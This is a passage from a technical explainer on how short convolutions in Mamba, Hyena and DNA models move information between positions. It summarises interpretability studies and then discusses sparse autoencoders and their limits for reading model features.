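Experiments on trained models suggest that these convolutions play an important role in moving information. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, studied a 48-layer Mamba with 370 million parameters. In their task, a text introduces Isaac, Lucas and Lauren, then says that Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to someone. The model should continue with "Lucas", and it was right about 96% of the time.

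To find the layers that carry information between positions, they replaced the input to every layer's convolution with values from an altered text. They then restored one layer at a time, always choosing the one that raised accuracy most, until accuracy reached about 90%. Every resulting set of restored layers included layers 15 and 39. Layer 0, which has the only convolution with a fixed table of slot scores, was missing from 82% of the sets, so its convolution was usually not needed to carry information between positions.

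Layer 39 stored each name in its state one position after the name appeared. Either an earlier layer or layer 39's own convolution had moved the names. To find out which, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso separately replaced the values entering each of the convolution's four slots. At the position after a name, the slot for the previous position was the one that mattered, which suggests that layer 39's convolution moved the names.

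Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, found a similar delay in a 24-layer Mamba with 130 million parameters. They used sequences in which A is followed by B and A later returns, so the model should predict B. Changing the state lowered the score for B most in layer 17. The important information entered that layer's state at the position after B, where the convolution's window covers both A and B. Changing either input to the convolution had a large effect on the prediction, so the convolution was combining A and B.

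In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) tested the same ability in small models trained from scratch. Each input listed 32 key-value pairs and then repeated one of the keys, and the model had to give that key's value. For example, "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C" should produce 3. The largest Mamba gave the correct answer an average probability of 90.3%. Mamba failed almost completely with no convolution or with a convolution of width 1, and performance jumped at width 2.

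They then corrupted the key and restored the convolution's output at one position at a time. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to some degree, the first layer's convolution moved the key's information to the next key. In the example, information about A would arrive at C, just after the value 2. The 2024 studies found the same delay in language models, but neither could explain it. The delay can't be essential to the task, because models with width-2 convolutions also learned to recall values, even though a width-2 window at C doesn't reach back to A.

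However, a short convolution isn't enough by itself. Hyena has one too, but its best average probability was only 29.9%. A short convolution also isn't always necessary. In a second task, keys and values were related through a tree structure and often weren't adjacent. Mamba reached 93.4% on this task without convolutions, using two layers for joining and retrieval, although it did better with convolutions.

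Training results are also consistent with convolutions having a simple, local role. *2Mamba2Furious* (2026) reports that adding a width-2 convolution to linear attention, a form of attention that uses less compute, gives most of the gain, and widths 3 and 4 add little. Bondaschi and colleagues found that convolution lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text from 30.68 to 27.55 in a small Mamba-2, but mattered less in models with more layers. Sieberling and colleagues note that Mamba-3 omits short convolutions, so its other parts must fill that role.

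Ku and colleagues trained versions of the Evo 2 design with 7 billion parameters on 400 billion DNA letters. A version whose convolutional blocks all used sequence-long filters had a perplexity of 2.87, compared with 4 for guessing equally among the four letters. Replacing two-thirds of those blocks with ones that used length-7 filters raised the perplexity only to 2.88. The short filters could therefore replace much of what the long filters contributed, but the comparison doesn't identify which motifs, if any, the short filters detect.

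### Sparse autoencoders

If an n-gram needs several channels, it makes sense to look for patterns across all of them. A sparse autoencoder does this by learning a set of features, each of which responds to a particular combination of channel values. For the vector x of all the channels at one position, feature i has the activation

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

where the vector eᵢ and the bias bᵢ are learned. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild x as the sum of fᵢ(x)dᵢ over all the features, where dᵢ is another learned vector. Training minimises

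‖x − Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding x. The second penalises feature activity, so only a few features are active at a time, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Features usually far outnumber channels, because superposition would allow a model to store more patterns than it has channels.

Suppose one channel is 1 when the previous event is *fail*, another is 1 when the current event is *login*, and each is otherwise 0. A feature with e = (1, 1) and b = −1 has an activation of 1 for *fail, login* and 0 when only one of the two events is in place, so it represents the pair even though neither channel does.

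Guan, He and Zhang (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, applied this method to HyenaDNA, a small Hyena model trained on the human genome. They trained an autoencoder with 8,192 features, 32 times the number of channels, on the values from the model's third layer for sequences of about 32,000 letters. They ran it on chromosome 14, counted a feature as active where its value exceeded 0.15, and compared the active positions, letter by letter, with binding sites listed in the JASPAR database.

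Some features matched single letters. One was active at the Cs throughout a 500-letter stretch. Others matched the sites of particular proteins, including two from the zinc finger family and one from a family involved in muscle development. Guan and colleagues describe these features as having relatively high precision and variable recall.

Low recall may partly reflect counting letters rather than whole sites. HyenaDNA reads from left to right, so it may recognise a site only near the site's end. A feature that was active on only the last two letters of every ten-letter site would detect every site but have a recall of 20%.

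The high precision may also be partly due to luck, because the best match for each motif is chosen from 8,192 features. Choosing features on one chromosome and scoring them on another would show how much. Guan and colleagues report no comparison with an untrained HyenaDNA, the kind of control that overturned Roy and colleagues' first Mamba results. This comparison matters most for the single-letter features, because the input already contains the letters. The listed sites are also predicted from sequence, so a match shows that a feature follows the motif but does not show that a protein binds there.

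*Genome-Factory* (2025), a software library that includes sparse autoencoders for DNA models, describes the autoencoders as an initial step rather than a fully validated tool for biological discovery.

### What features replace

Interpreting a feature instead of a single filter is an advantage in a depthwise model, where one channel can hold so little. But most of the earlier steps are still necessary, including listing the windows that activate the feature, choosing a threshold, looking for several patterns among the matches and testing whether the model uses the feature.

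Features are less useful for learning how a model computes something. Wang and colleagues trained autoencoders on Mamba and on Pythia, a transformer of similar size with no such convolutions. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most closely with it over a million tokens. The average correlation was 0.74, almost as high as the 0.76 between two Pythia models trained from different random starts. Two very different designs therefore produced much the same features, so we can infer little from a feature's meaning about whether a convolution produced it. The closest matches were mostly features for single tokens, which don't require a convolution.

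The list of features also depends on the autoencoder. When Wang and colleagues trained a second set of autoencoders on the same Pythia model, the average correlation between the two sets' features was 0.81. An n-gram missing from one list may therefore appear in another.

A feature also has no slot scores. Its activation in a later layer depends on everything the model has read, and the autoencoder doesn't break that activation down by event or filter. Connecting a feature to a convolution would require changing the convolution's inputs slot by slot, as Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did in layer 39, and measuring the effect on the feature.
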